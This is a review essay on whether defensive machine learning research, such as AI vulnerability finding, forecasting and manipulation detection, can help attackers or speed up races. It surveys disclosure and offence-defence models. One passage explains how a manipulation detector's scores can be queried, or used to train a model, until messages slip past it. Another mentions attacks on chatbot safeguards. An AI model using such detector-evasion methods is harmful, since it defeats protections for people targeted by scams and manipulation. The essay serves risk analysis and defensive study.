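# Can Machine Learning Research Meant to Protect Society Do Net Harm? Help to Attackers and Faster Races

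## What defensive machine learning research is, and three ways it could backfire

Defensive machine learning research uses machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, to protect society or its institutions. Some researchers build programs that find and fix flaws in software. For example, a model might read a banking app's code, find a mistake that would let a stranger log in as someone else, and draft a fix for the next update. Others work on forecasts and advice for decision-makers, such as a model that gives a health ministry the odds of a bad flu season before it decides how many hospital beds to keep free. A third group works on detecting manipulation, which most people encounter through filters that flag scams such as fake messages from the tax office.

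All three strands could also do harm. A program that finds a software flaw for a bank would also find it for a thief, a forecast can alarm a government into acting too quickly, and a swindler can use a scam filter to learn which of his messages will get through. Researchers can judge whether the protection outweighs the harm much better for software than for forecasting or manipulation, where they have far less evidence.

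### Warnings in the founding texts

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorts the open problems in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, into four groups. Three concern the AI system itself: how to make it withstand attacks and surprises, how to monitor it, and how to steer its goals. The fourth, external safety, concerns the world around the system. It includes software security because AI systems run alongside ordinary software, and someone who breaks into that software may be able to take over the system. It includes forecasting because a reliable technology is still dangerous when the institutions in charge of it decide badly. Nuclear weapons were dependable throughout the Cold War, yet misunderstanding between governments led to several close calls.

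They also expected machine learning to help attackers. Hacking takes specialised skill, and a model tuned for hacking could sharply lower that barrier. They advised working on "techniques that are clearly defensive", such as models that spot intruders, recognise disguised malicious code, predict the next phase of an attack or apply security patches. They conceded that the severity of the risk was speculative.

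A year later Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside drew the line more explicitly in a post in the Pragmatic AI Safety series on the Effective Altruism Forum. They counted malware detectors as defensive but not automated penetration testers, which break into a system to show its owner the way in. They also listed criticisms of the area. One was that it can only do good if funders "strongly disincentivize gain-of-function attack capabilities". ("Gain-of-function" is a virology term for experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.) Another was that nobody should make large commitments before some exploratory work. Hendrycks and Woodside did not endorse every criticism, but they thought readers should know them.

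Defensive and offensive research are harder to separate than they seem. The 2021 paper recommends models that detect vulnerabilities in code, and the 2022 post mentions finding and patching flaws at scale as an example of what defenders already do. Penetration testers also start by finding flaws. Defensive programs differ in the next step, which is to write a patch instead of an exploit. Security researchers still dispute whether defenders can do their job well without also building attack tools.

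Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that forecasting models could gather more information than human forecasters, work faster and avoid partisanship. They cautioned that leaders might rely on such a tool too much, and that it would have to present its results carefully to avoid encouraging its operators to take risks. On over-reliance, they cited research on risk compensation, the tendency of people who feel protected to take more chances. Hendrycks and Woodside added a criticism from the essayist Nassim Taleb, who holds that depending on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more exposed to rare disasters.

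In the 2022 post, the two also expressed the opposite hope, that better forecasts could reduce the risk of hasty deployments by people who wrongly believe that their rivals are further ahead. An accurate forecast would give company or government leaders who overestimate a rival reason to slow down, but it would show those who underestimate one that they have less time than they thought.

Manipulation detection has less precedent in earlier work. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, described a danger they called eroded epistemics, in which personalised disinformation and highly persuasive AI systems damage a society's ability to reason together. They listed twelve research problems, but detecting manipulation as such is not among them. The closest are making AI systems honest and improving political leaders' judgement. The textbook unit *Systemic Safety* does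 list disinformation, along with cyber-attacks and pandemics, as a threat that AI could help to reduce.

### How protection turns into harm

Defensive research can help attackers in two ways, direct reuse and inversion, which together make up its offensive spillover.

In direct reuse, an attacker simply runs the defender's tool or reads the defender's results. An attacker with a flaw-finding program can find zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers use before a fix is available. A successful defensive project can also add to the n-days, which are publicly known flaws that usually have a fix but can still be exploited on systems nobody has updated. The update gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was, and they can then attack everyone who is slow to install it.

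*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes an example from outside software security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a language model for writing fake news, because they believed that copying a malicious actor's methods would help people build protections. They published the code, gave the larger version of the model to researchers who asked by email, and released it to everyone several months later.

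Inversion means using a detector to produce content that evades it. Suppose a detector gives every message a score between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning "certainly manipulative". Anyone who can query it can write twenty versions of a message and send the one with the lowest score. An attacker with more access can use the scores to train a model. The model writes a message, the detector scores it, and the training procedure makes low-scoring messages more likely. After enough rounds, the model may write manipulation that the detector lets through. Shevlane and Dafoe call the underlying property transferability, since knowledge of how a detection system works can sometimes help an attacker avoid it. The risk depends a good deal on access. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it might be practical to defend a model that its owner never releases and that outsiders can query only a limited number of times.

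Race acceleration means that defensive research speeds up competition between states or companies, or leads them to cut their safety effort while competing. It can happen without an attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the pressure with Boeing, which made unsafe design choices on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Defensive research could add to such pressure through a forecast that a rival is close, or through protections that make moving quickly seem safe. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work creates a false perception of safety and so brings deployment forward. They replied that many companies at the time had no credible safety effort to be complacent about, but accepted that the field should guard against this later. By contrast, they expected better cyberdefences to make conflict between great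 powers less likely by making cyberattacks less rewarding. Both positions rest on reasoning rather than measurements.

A fourth, indirect route is a capabilities externality, a gain in general AI ability that comes as a side effect of safety or defensive research. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two improvements on the same starting model. One raises only the model's score on a safety measure, while the other also raises its general ability. Someone who looks only at the safety measure cannot tell them apart, although the second model is more useful to people who want to do damage. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to report both safety and general ability, for instance how well a system flags unusual images and how accurately it classifies ordinary ones.

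The strands differ in how exposed they are to this problem. Hendrycks and Woodside judged that most cyberdefence work was engineering that left the underlying models unchanged. They were less sure about forecasting, which they called a tentative area. They listed the criticism that prediction is the essence of intelligence, and said that researchers should discourage the work if it began to feed general ability. The questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika drew up for authors asks whether a project advances "general prediction", and a forecasting project can hardly answer no. These judgements date from 2022, when Hendrycks and Woodside still described forecasting as fairly outside the abilities of current models.

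### The net effect and the world without the research

The net effect of a piece of defensive research is the protection gained, minus the added harm from attackers, minus the added harm from faster races. Each amount is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the research. If a published tool leads criminals to a flaw they would have found themselves a month later, the research is responsible for only that month of break-ins. Likewise, if the research leads a vendor to fix a flaw that its own staff would have fixed a week later, it adds only a week of protection.

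Capabilities externalities affect all three amounts, since a more capable model can help defenders, attackers and competitors. The sum leaves out other harms. For example, Hendrycks and Woodside list the criticism that tools for detecting unusual behaviour make totalitarian rule more feasible.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term counterfactual possession for knowledge that an attacker would acquire even without publication, by discovering it independently or getting it from other attackers. For software flaws, analysts express part of this as a rediscovery rate, the chance that someone else independently finds the same flaw within a given time. A lower rate gives defenders a longer head start, the period in which they have a tool or knowledge that attackers lack. In this account, publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but unable to produce it themselves.

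Researchers often defend a risky paper by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to set this defense aside and consider which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible test for a publication norm, because otherwise every team could dismiss its own restraint as pointless by pointing to the next team. But it is a poor way to estimate how much harm a particular tool did. That estimate should count only the counterfactual uplift, the part of an attacker's gain that would not have come from another source at about the same time, and a rival paper two months later is such a source.

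The harm depends on how defenders respond as well as on the size of the uplift. The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what a defender must spend to stop the attack. Scholars of international relations developed the idea for weapons such as the machine gun, and Shevlane and Dafoe extended it to pieces of knowledge. In their analysis, knowledge of software flaws often favours the defender, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and updates spread over the internet, often without any action by the user.

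Few other fields can fix their weaknesses as easily as software can. Researchers have not managed to make a working HIV vaccine, so a paper on how to make a similar virus would do little to help defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key, and wrote that the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Manipulation looks closer to these cases than to software, because an update can't fix people's susceptibility to manipulative messages. Results from software security therefore can't be assumed to apply to the other strands, and Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably has weaker security benefits in AI research than in computer security.

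The framework does not cover the full net effect. It addresses intentional misuse but leaves out structural dangers, such as military instability and faster races.

### Why the order of arrival matters

An attack technology can do much less harm if the protection against it arrives first. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early version of this idea among the Mohists of China's Warring States era, who tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the modern version. He argued that some people will get around bans on a profitable technology, but that people can influence how fast different technologies develop and in what order. In his view, they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that reduce the dangers of others. For example,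 vaccines, sensors and protective gear should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating machines should come before many independent powers can build such machines. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, except when made by countries "we identify as responsible", which would gain an advantage over potential enemies. This exception is hard to reconcile with the worry about races, since every country considers itself responsible.

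*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that defence would have to be effective in every domain where an attack could be catastrophic, which is a very strong requirement. This counts against relying on defensive technology alone, but it does not show that defensive research does harm, and the paper allows that such work may avoid some risks.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a different challenge, a simple model in which speeding up all of science improves safety, even if nobody controls the sequence. Large organisations hold the newest knowledge and use it for protection. Small organisations, the potential attackers, lag T years behind. Let g be the yearly growth rate of science, and let s and o be the shares of new knowledge that are protective and offensive. The ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is then

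(s/o) × (1 + g)^T

which rises with g, whatever the values of s and o. Take equal shares and a lag of 20 years. At 2% growth the ratio is about 1.49, and at 3% it is about 1.81. Now suppose that AI gives small groups half of the knowledge they would otherwise have to wait for. The two figures drop to about 1.20 and 1.29, so the lead shrinks and so does the reward for speed. If AI closed the gap completely, growth would make no difference at all. The model also assumes that large organisations only protect. It leaves out competition between powerful states or companies, and with it the whole of race acceleration.

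Society can slow the use of a technology without slowing research on it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) formally analyses how quickly society should scale up a risky technology. In its model, a slower roll-out gives laws, institutions and technical protections time to develop. One extension assumes that harm is harder to mitigate once the technology is in large-scale use. On this view, fast work on protections is compatible with a slow roll-out, as long as that work does not itself speed up the roll-out.

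Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the net effect. Formal models can show which quantities matter and whether each one increases or reduces harm, but their sizes have to be measured or estimated in other ways. Controlled tests give the cleanest measurements, although attackers in a laboratory seldom have the patience or alternatives of real ones. Field data come from real attackers and victims, but nobody can observe the same year without the research for comparison. A case report can establish that harm can happen in a particular way, without showing how often it does. Historical cases are nearly the only way to observe a race from start to finish, though they involve old technology and their causes are disputed. Experts can weigh everything together, but their estimates are the hardest to check.

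## Formal models of when finding software flaws helps defenders

People who hunt for software flaws usually assume that their work makes everyone safer. In 2004, Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* expressed that assumption as an inequality that data could in principle confirm or refute. Economists and computer scientists have since modelled disclosure deadlines, rising investment on both sides, early access to AI models and overloaded repair teams. Whether finding flaws helps defenders still depends heavily on the rediscovery rate, which Rescorla could only estimate indirectly.

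### Rescorla's inequality

Rescorla compared two possible histories of the same flaw. In one, a well-meaning researcher finds it and tells the vendor, who announces the flaw and releases a fix on the same day. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into machines whose owners have not updated. In the other, an attacker finds the flaw first and exploits it quietly with a few associates. Eventually a victim notices and tells the vendor, and the same announcement and public wave of attacks follow.

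Call the cost of the public wave C_pub, the cost of the quiet phase C_priv, and the probability that somebody else finds the flaw p. A researcher who tells the vendor brings on C_pub for certain. If she keeps quiet, the cost is zero unless an attacker finds the flaw too, and then it is C_priv + C_pub. Telling the vendor lowers the expected cost only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the quiet phase does as much damage as the public wave, p has to be above 50% for finding the flaw to help defenders. Rescorla thought that quiet attackers almost certainly break in at a lower rate than the crowd that follows an announcement, although they may pick more valuable targets. His simplifying assumptions mostly favoured disclosure. For example, he treated everyone who might rediscover the flaw as an attacker, although some would be researchers who would report it.

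He had no direct measurements of p, so he inferred it from how quickly flaws run out. If a program has a fixed stock of flaws and researchers find them in no particular order, they should find fewer each year as the stock shrinks. The speed of that decline gives the chance that someone will find any given flaw. If a flaw takes θ years to find on average, the chance that someone finds it within a year is 1 − e^(−1/θ), which is about 9.5% when θ is 10 years and 2% when it is 50.

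Rescorla then looked for the decline in a public database of vulnerabilities. He found no statistically reliable fall in the discovery rate for any of the operating systems he studied, which were Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He could not rule out that the discovery rate was constant. If it was, the supply of flaws is practically endless, two people are very unlikely to find the same flaw, and fixing one does little to make the next attack harder.

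Critics attacked the assumption that people find flaws in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon wrote on a mailing list that he often found bugs that others were likely to find too. Rescorla answered that rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. On another list, Cramer (2004) objected that Rescorla had reached a very low p by comparing a huge stock of flaws with the few that people had found, which ignored how discovery often works. Rescorla concedes in his paper that if researchers always found flaws in the same order, someone else would soon find any flaw that the first researcher kept secret, and disclosure would look much better.

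### How often two people find the same flaw

Two research groups published better estimates in 2017. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a think tank, obtained a small private collection of zero-days for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. On average, 5.76% of these flaws became public within a year, and fewer than 1% within 90 days. According to the security company Sophos, the flaws and their exploits in the RAND study had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter more than 9.5 years.

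Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from public and company records. At least two parties had independently reported 12.7% of them. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798), 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system (77 of 352). For OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, only 2 of 57 flaws had a second finder. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of second reports arrived within a month of the first.

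Herr and colleagues had to correct the first version of their study, from July 2017. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* summarised that version as a rate of 15–20%. Some entries that Chrome's bug tracker labelled as duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system, or from one person who had reported the same flaw more than once. When they checked the records by hand and removed these entries, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points.

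Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap between their figures and RAND's to differences in data and method. RAND's team measured how often a flaw in a private stock became public knowledge, whereas Herr and colleagues measured how often two people reported the same flaw to a vendor. The software also differs, since Herr and colleagues' data include Chrome, Firefox and Android, which attract many bug hunters who search the same code and may use the same tools. Flaws that survive for years in a private stock are probably harder to find than average. However, the public records may understate rediscovery, because few people have a reason to report a flaw again once the vendor has published it.

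Neither study measures p, the chance in Rescorla's inequality that an attacker finds the flaw, and attackers do not report their finds to Google. Even so, his test is demanding if p is close to either study's estimate. At RAND's 5.76%, disclosure lowers the expected cost only if the quiet phase costs more than 16 times as much as the public wave. At 12.7%, it has to cost about seven times as much. Governments face the same calculation when they decide whether to keep a flaw for spying or report it to the vendor. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint conference talk by Ablon, Herr and colleagues (2017), Ablon explained how RAND's results support both choices. Rare rediscovery may mean that a vendor who fixes one flaw gains only modest protection, but any chance above zero that someone else finds it may be too risky.

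### A worked example with invented numbers

Rescorla treated the wave of attacks after an announcement as a certain cost. It is more realistic to give it a probability, because attackers have to work out how to exploit the flaw from the published fix, and they may fail or not bother. Searching for a flaw then pays if

r × Z > w × N

Here r is the chance that attackers find the flaw on their own, and Z is the loss if they do so before a fix exists. Similarly, w is the chance that they turn the published fix into a working attack, and N is the resulting loss on systems not yet updated. All the numbers in the table are invented, with Z fixed at 100 and N at 40.

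| Case | r | w | Expected loss without searching (r × Z) | Expected loss with searching (w × N) | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.05 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.8 | helps |
| AI makes fixes easier to weaponise | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5 | 8 | harms |
| AI also makes flaws easier to find | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 8 | helps |

An AI tool can therefore reverse the answer twice, depending on which attacker skill it improves. Once w has risen to 0.2, searching helps only if r is above 0.08. RAND's estimate of r is below 0.08 and the estimate from Herr and colleagues is above it, so with these numbers, whether searching helps would depend on which of two careful studies is used. Faster updating could make searching helpful even at low values of r. If users installed fixes quickly enough to halve N to 20, the expected loss from searching would be 4, and searching would help even at r = 0.05.

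The example covers only one flaw and the choice of whether to search for it. It ignores other defenders, who might have published a fix for the same flaw a little later anyway.

Early tests suggest that AI may raise r, though perhaps less than one would expect. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI systems could find real flaws that another AI system had already found and reported. Together, the systems found most of the flaws, but no single run did. Repeating runs found more, as did using several models, because the models missed partly different flaws. The systems were given the files that contained the flaws, which is easier than searching a whole program. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models each had three attempts at six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The best, GPT-5.5, identified the target flaw in 5 of 18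 attempts, and the other two did so in 1 and 0. A determined attacker can run a model far more than three times, so these results do not set an upper limit on r.

Some models of flaw hunting leave out w and N. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) uses game theory to examine the traditional argument that software becomes safer when anyone can inspect its code, because more people find and fix problems. The model supports that argument, but it excludes everything that happens after someone finds a flaw, and the case against searching rests entirely on what happens then.

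### Disclosure deadlines

A researcher who has found a flaw can tell the vendor at once and the public later. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator who decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor who decides when to release a fix. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the best policy in that model lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. Immediate publication leaves every user exposed before a fix exists, while a vendor without a deadline has less reason to hurry. The software industry settled on a 90-day deadline, with a possible 30-day extension.

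In a later model, Choi and colleagues (2010) assumed that a fix protects only the people who install it, while announcing the flaw helps attackers reverse-engineer it. Canann (2019) added an attacker who seeks profit, and found that disclosure makes society better off only if enough users install the fix and zero-days are so cheap that attackers would strike even without disclosure.

Landolt and colleagues identify three conditions for a deadline to work. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must fix it before anyone rediscovers it, and most users must be able to update before attackers turn the fix into an attack. These conditions correspond to a low r during secrecy and a low w after it. They argue that AI weakens all three at once. That makes the right deadline harder to choose, because faster rediscovery is a reason to shorten the secrecy, but if attackers can weaponise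 a fix within hours, users need more time to update before the details come out.

### What happens when both sides invest more

The models above hold each side's effort fixed. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws, rising investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

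In a simple example with invented numbers, a program has ten flaws. Attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with the same probability, independently, and the defenders immediately fix whatever they find. The attackers get in if they find at least one flaw that the defenders missed. When each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attackers succeed 61% of the time. At 50% they succeed 94% of the time, because both sides know many flaws but not all the same ones. At 90% their success rate falls back to 61%, and at 99% it is only 9%, because the defenders have already fixed almost every flaw the attackers know.

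An AI tool that both attackers and defenders have could therefore do harm in neglected software but good in software that experts have already searched thoroughly. A defensive research programme that stops halfway could leave software less secure than before, even if continuing would eventually have made it more secure.

Defenders reach the favourable end of this curve only if they can find nearly all the flaws. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repeated finding and fixing achieves this. They study attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards, but their reasoning carries over to a list of software flaws. It requires that every remaining weakness has at least some minimum chance ε of being found in each round, that repairs work, and that later updates do not undo them. With N weaknesses,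 the expected number of rounds until none is left is then at most N/ε, and the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 50 weaknesses and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, defenders can be 99% sure that none remain after 171 rounds.

The result changes if the list of weaknesses keeps growing, as it does for most software because programmers keep adding code. Defenders will still fix each weakness eventually, but at any moment there may be others they have not reached, and a patient attacker needs only one. Even without new code, the list may take years to run out. Rescorla found flat discovery rates, and even unchanged versions of an operating system did not clearly run out of flaws within the years he studied.

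### Giving defenders the new model first

Garfinkel and Dafoe's result concerns how much each side spends. When attackers and defenders rely on the same AI models, the company that builds a model can also choose who gets it first. Landolt and colleagues treat that choice as a game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The company moves first and decides when each of the other two receives its new model. The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three software flaws, in rounds that each represent a week.

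The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and then wait for users to install it. In the model, this wait is nine weeks, based on published figures for how long software companies take to fix vulnerabilities. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and build an exploit. After the patch ships, he can also find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Each player attempts one step a week, with a probability of success that depends on the player's AI model. Once the attacker has a working exploit, he can do damage every week in proportion to the share of systems without the patch.

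The company can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker. Its payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for every week of delay. For each option, Landolt and colleagues solve the contest between defender and attacker by working backwards from the last week, and then pick the option with the highest payoff.

Landolt and colleagues ran the game for five successive models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. When both sides always had the same model, stronger models raised the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rose to −9.47 and the attack frequency fell to 0.26. They conclude that the defender's welfare depends on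 the capability gap between the two sides, not on the level they share.

They attribute the result to the defender having more steps to complete. In their game, the expected time to finish a series of steps is the sum of 1/κ over the steps, where κ is the weekly chance of success at each one. With their figures for Mythos Preview, the attacker has a working exploit after about 7 weeks, and the defender ships her patch after about 10. With their figures for GPT-4o, the oldest model, the defender ships first, after about 35 weeks, and the attacker is ready after about 39. The attacker's lead therefore depends partly on the newer models' success rates, as well as on the number of steps.

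The results then depend on those success rates, which nobody has measured. Landolt and colleagues estimated them with an adapted version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates and reaches a consensus. Their five experts were personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all run on the language model GPT-5.1. The personas read benchmark results, which show how often AI models complete whole tasks, and converted them into weekly chances of success at single steps. Good language models can sometimes forecast about as well as groups of people, but five personas on one model will tend to share its mistakes. Human security experts might also be wrong, but they would have different experience to draw on.

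To test their conclusion, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of success rates for each new model, using the spread of the five personas' answers as the measure of uncertainty. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the model. This shows that the conclusion holds despite disagreement among the personas, but not that it would hold if GPT-5.1 had misjudged, say, how much harder it is to test a patch for a hospital network than to solve a coding benchmark.

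Landolt and colleagues also had to assume the cost of delay. They had no public data on it, so they tried a range of values and chose one at which the length of the early-access period was a real trade-off. They therefore present their best period for Mythos Preview, 24 weeks, as approximate. The direction of the result is less surprising than its size, because in the game the defender gets a better tool, the attacker does not, and the new model cannot leak to the attacker early. The game also does not let a rival company release an equally strong model during those 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between companies, where any race acceleration would occur, to future work.

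In their sensitivity tests, the defender's rates of writing and testing patches had the largest effect on attacks and welfare, while the attacker's skill at working backwards from a patch had the smallest. This differs from the worked example, where a rise in w turned a gain into a loss, because the attackers in the game are already good at finding flaws themselves (in the example's terms, their r is high). They therefore learn little from patches that they could not have learned anyway.

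### When the repair queue is full

Finding flaws faster could be pointless or even harmful when repair teams are already busy writing and testing patches. Several papers from 2026 study this possibility with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In these models, flaws arrive like customers and repair teams fix them at a limited speed.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, gives the most pessimistic model, in which AI multiplies the speed of discovery by a factor k. Only some of the findings need action, and those join a backlog that the organisation works through at a fixed maximum rate. The backlog starts to grow once k exceeds the repair capacity divided by the ordinary flow of findings that need action. A hypothetical firm that receives 3 such findings a month and can fix 12 can cope with a fourfold increase. If discovery becomes six times faster, 18 findings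 arrive each month and the backlog grows by 6 a month. The surge may not last, because faster searching uses up the old flaws. In the long run, the flow depends on how many new flaws programmers introduce.

In Faghani's model, an overloaded team also sets priorities badly, so dangerous flaws wait behind trivial ones. Attackers turn findings into exploits faster, and a compromised system endangers the systems connected to it. He simulated 260 connected systems and found that total risk rose with k. He writes in the abstract that isolating systems from each other can work better than faster repair in networks with a few central hubs. In his results for such a network, however, the risk score was 0.657 with doubled repair capacity, 0.828 with isolation, and 0.623 with both.

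A more basic limitation is that the model assigns risk only to flaws in the backlog, and none to undiscovered flaws. With no discovery, the backlog would be empty and nobody would break in, so the model can't show a benefit from finding flaws, only a larger or smaller harm. This assumption would be reasonable if attackers learned of every flaw as soon as defenders did and could never find one by themselves. Faghani also did not calibrate the parameter that controls how strongly a backlog helps attacks spread, although he tested a range of values.

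Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, make the opposite assumption, that attackers can find a flaw before the defender does. In their model, each attacker who uses a flaw attracts others until the defender finds and fixes it. Every flaw enters the repair queue sooner or later, so faster discovery does not add to the long-run workload. Their main result is that the expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the growth rate of the attacker population is below both the defender's rate of discovery and her spare repair capacity, the rate at which she can fix flaws minus the rate at which new ones appear.

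In their numerical example, attackers multiply at a rate of 0.15, the defender discovers flaws at a rate of 0.25, and her spare repair capacity is 0.20. The expected number of attacks per flaw is 34. AI then doubles the speed at which the defender finds and fixes flaws and the speed at which attackers recruit others. The defender's spare capacity rises to 1.20 and her discovery rate to 0.50. The attackers' growth rate more than doubles, to 0.55, because they leave a flaw at the same pace as before. It now exceeds the discovery rate, so the expected number of attacks per flaw is infinite. This happens because a few flaws stay hidden for a very long time and attract very many attacks. The result also depends on attackers' interest in a flaw growing without limit. In a second version of the model, where interest fades, the expected number stays finite.

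Cosandal and colleagues find that a defender with a fixed budget does best by keeping her discovery rate equal to her spare repair capacity. A team should therefore invest in finding flaws if it finds them slowly, and in fixing them if it has a long repair queue. Because patches give attackers no clues in their model, faster discovery can only help, whereas in Faghani's model it can only harm. Most real software lies between these extremes, at a point that depends on how much attackers learn from the defenders' work (w) and how much they could find alone (r).

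*Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) fitted a queue model to open-source bug reports and several years of security tickets from a logistics company. From the dates on which people reported and closed problems, the model could estimate the number of staff at work with 91–96% accuracy. This supports treating repair as a queue with limited capacity. The data do not include attacks, so they cannot show whether a longer queue leads to more break-ins.

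Costs lead to a similar conclusion. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) add up the costs of generating suspected flaws, confirming them, preparing repairs, and reviewing and releasing those repairs. They then divide the total by the number of suspected flaws that turn out to be genuine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI tool produces 1,000 reports at $5 each and that an expert paid $100 an hour spends one hour checking each report. If 100 reports are genuine and each takes ten more hours to fix, one fix costs $2,050. If the reports were free, it would still cost $2,000. Cheaper AI searching therefore saves very little unless the human work also gets faster, and a large number of poor reports raises the cost of each fix. Pesoli and colleagues think that open-source projects will suffer most, because their capacity to review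 reports does not grow with the number they receive.

In Faghani's model, flaws wait longer for a fix once discovery outpaces repair capacity. Such a slowdown had not clearly appeared by 2026. *SoK* (2026) found that the median time from report to fix in a large programme for reporting flaws stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. However, these medians include only flaws that vendors have fixed, so a growing backlog of unfixed flaws might not show up in them.

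## Formal models of how forecasts and defences can speed up a race

Defensive research could make a race more dangerous without helping any attacker, but most models of software flaws leave out rival companies and states. Political scientists and economists have modelled such rivalries over weapons, risky technologies and AI in general. Applying their models to defensive machine learning research requires extra assumptions.

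### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that the steps states take to protect themselves often make other states less secure. Between the world wars, for example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. This problem, which Jervis called the security dilemma, can start an arms race between two states that both want only to keep what they have.

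The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell them apart** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel secure |
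| **States can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought that Europe before the First World War came close to the doubly dangerous case, because its leaders believed that attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. The table is open to dispute, since *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) uses a formal model of two states to argue that a greater advantage for attack can sometimes lead to better outcomes.

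Jervis counts a weapon as purely defensive if it can keep others out but cannot enter their territory. A program that only writes and installs patches would pass this test, while one that finds flaws in any software would not. But passing does not always reassure a rival. Jervis quotes a German foreign minister who expected in 1936 that Germany's new western fortifications would change the foreign policies of Central European countries, because France could no longer come to their aid. A state with excellent cyberdefences might also feel freer to attack, and missile defence raised the same worry during the Cold War.

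Jervis also discussed a case of defensive research. Missiles on submarines deter a nuclear attack because the enemy cannot find them all, so a peaceful state could reassure its rivals by giving up research on hunting submarines. But without that research, the state can't know what rivals might be able to do to its submarines. Security researchers give a similar reason for building attack tools.

### Cyberdefence that looks like preparation for an attack

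Hoffman (2021) applied this reasoning to machine learning in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. He described a possible worst case and argued for it without a mathematical model.

His argument starts from a weakness of machine learning defences. A vendor can patch a flaw in ordinary software, but when someone finds inputs that fool a malware detector, the developers have to retrain it, and the retrained detector may misclassify different inputs. Researchers studying one antivirus product found strings of characters that they could add to almost any malicious file. With the strings added, the product classified 84% of 384 malicious files as harmless. The vendor disputed that the trick was universal and said it had fixed the flaw.

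An attacker who wants to fool a well-guarded detector gains a lot from stealing the model or its training data, or from tampering with the model during development, but he has to break in long before the attack. The defender is also tempted to break in. She can't train her detector against every possible trick, so the surest way to prepare is to get into the attacker's network and see which tools he has.

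If the attacker discovers her there, he cannot tell whether she is collecting information to improve her detector or preparing to attack him, and in a crisis he may assume the worst. In Jervis's terms, offence and defence have become harder to tell apart, and both sides gain by acting early. Hoffman feared that this would intensify competition in peacetime and push states towards striking first in a crisis.

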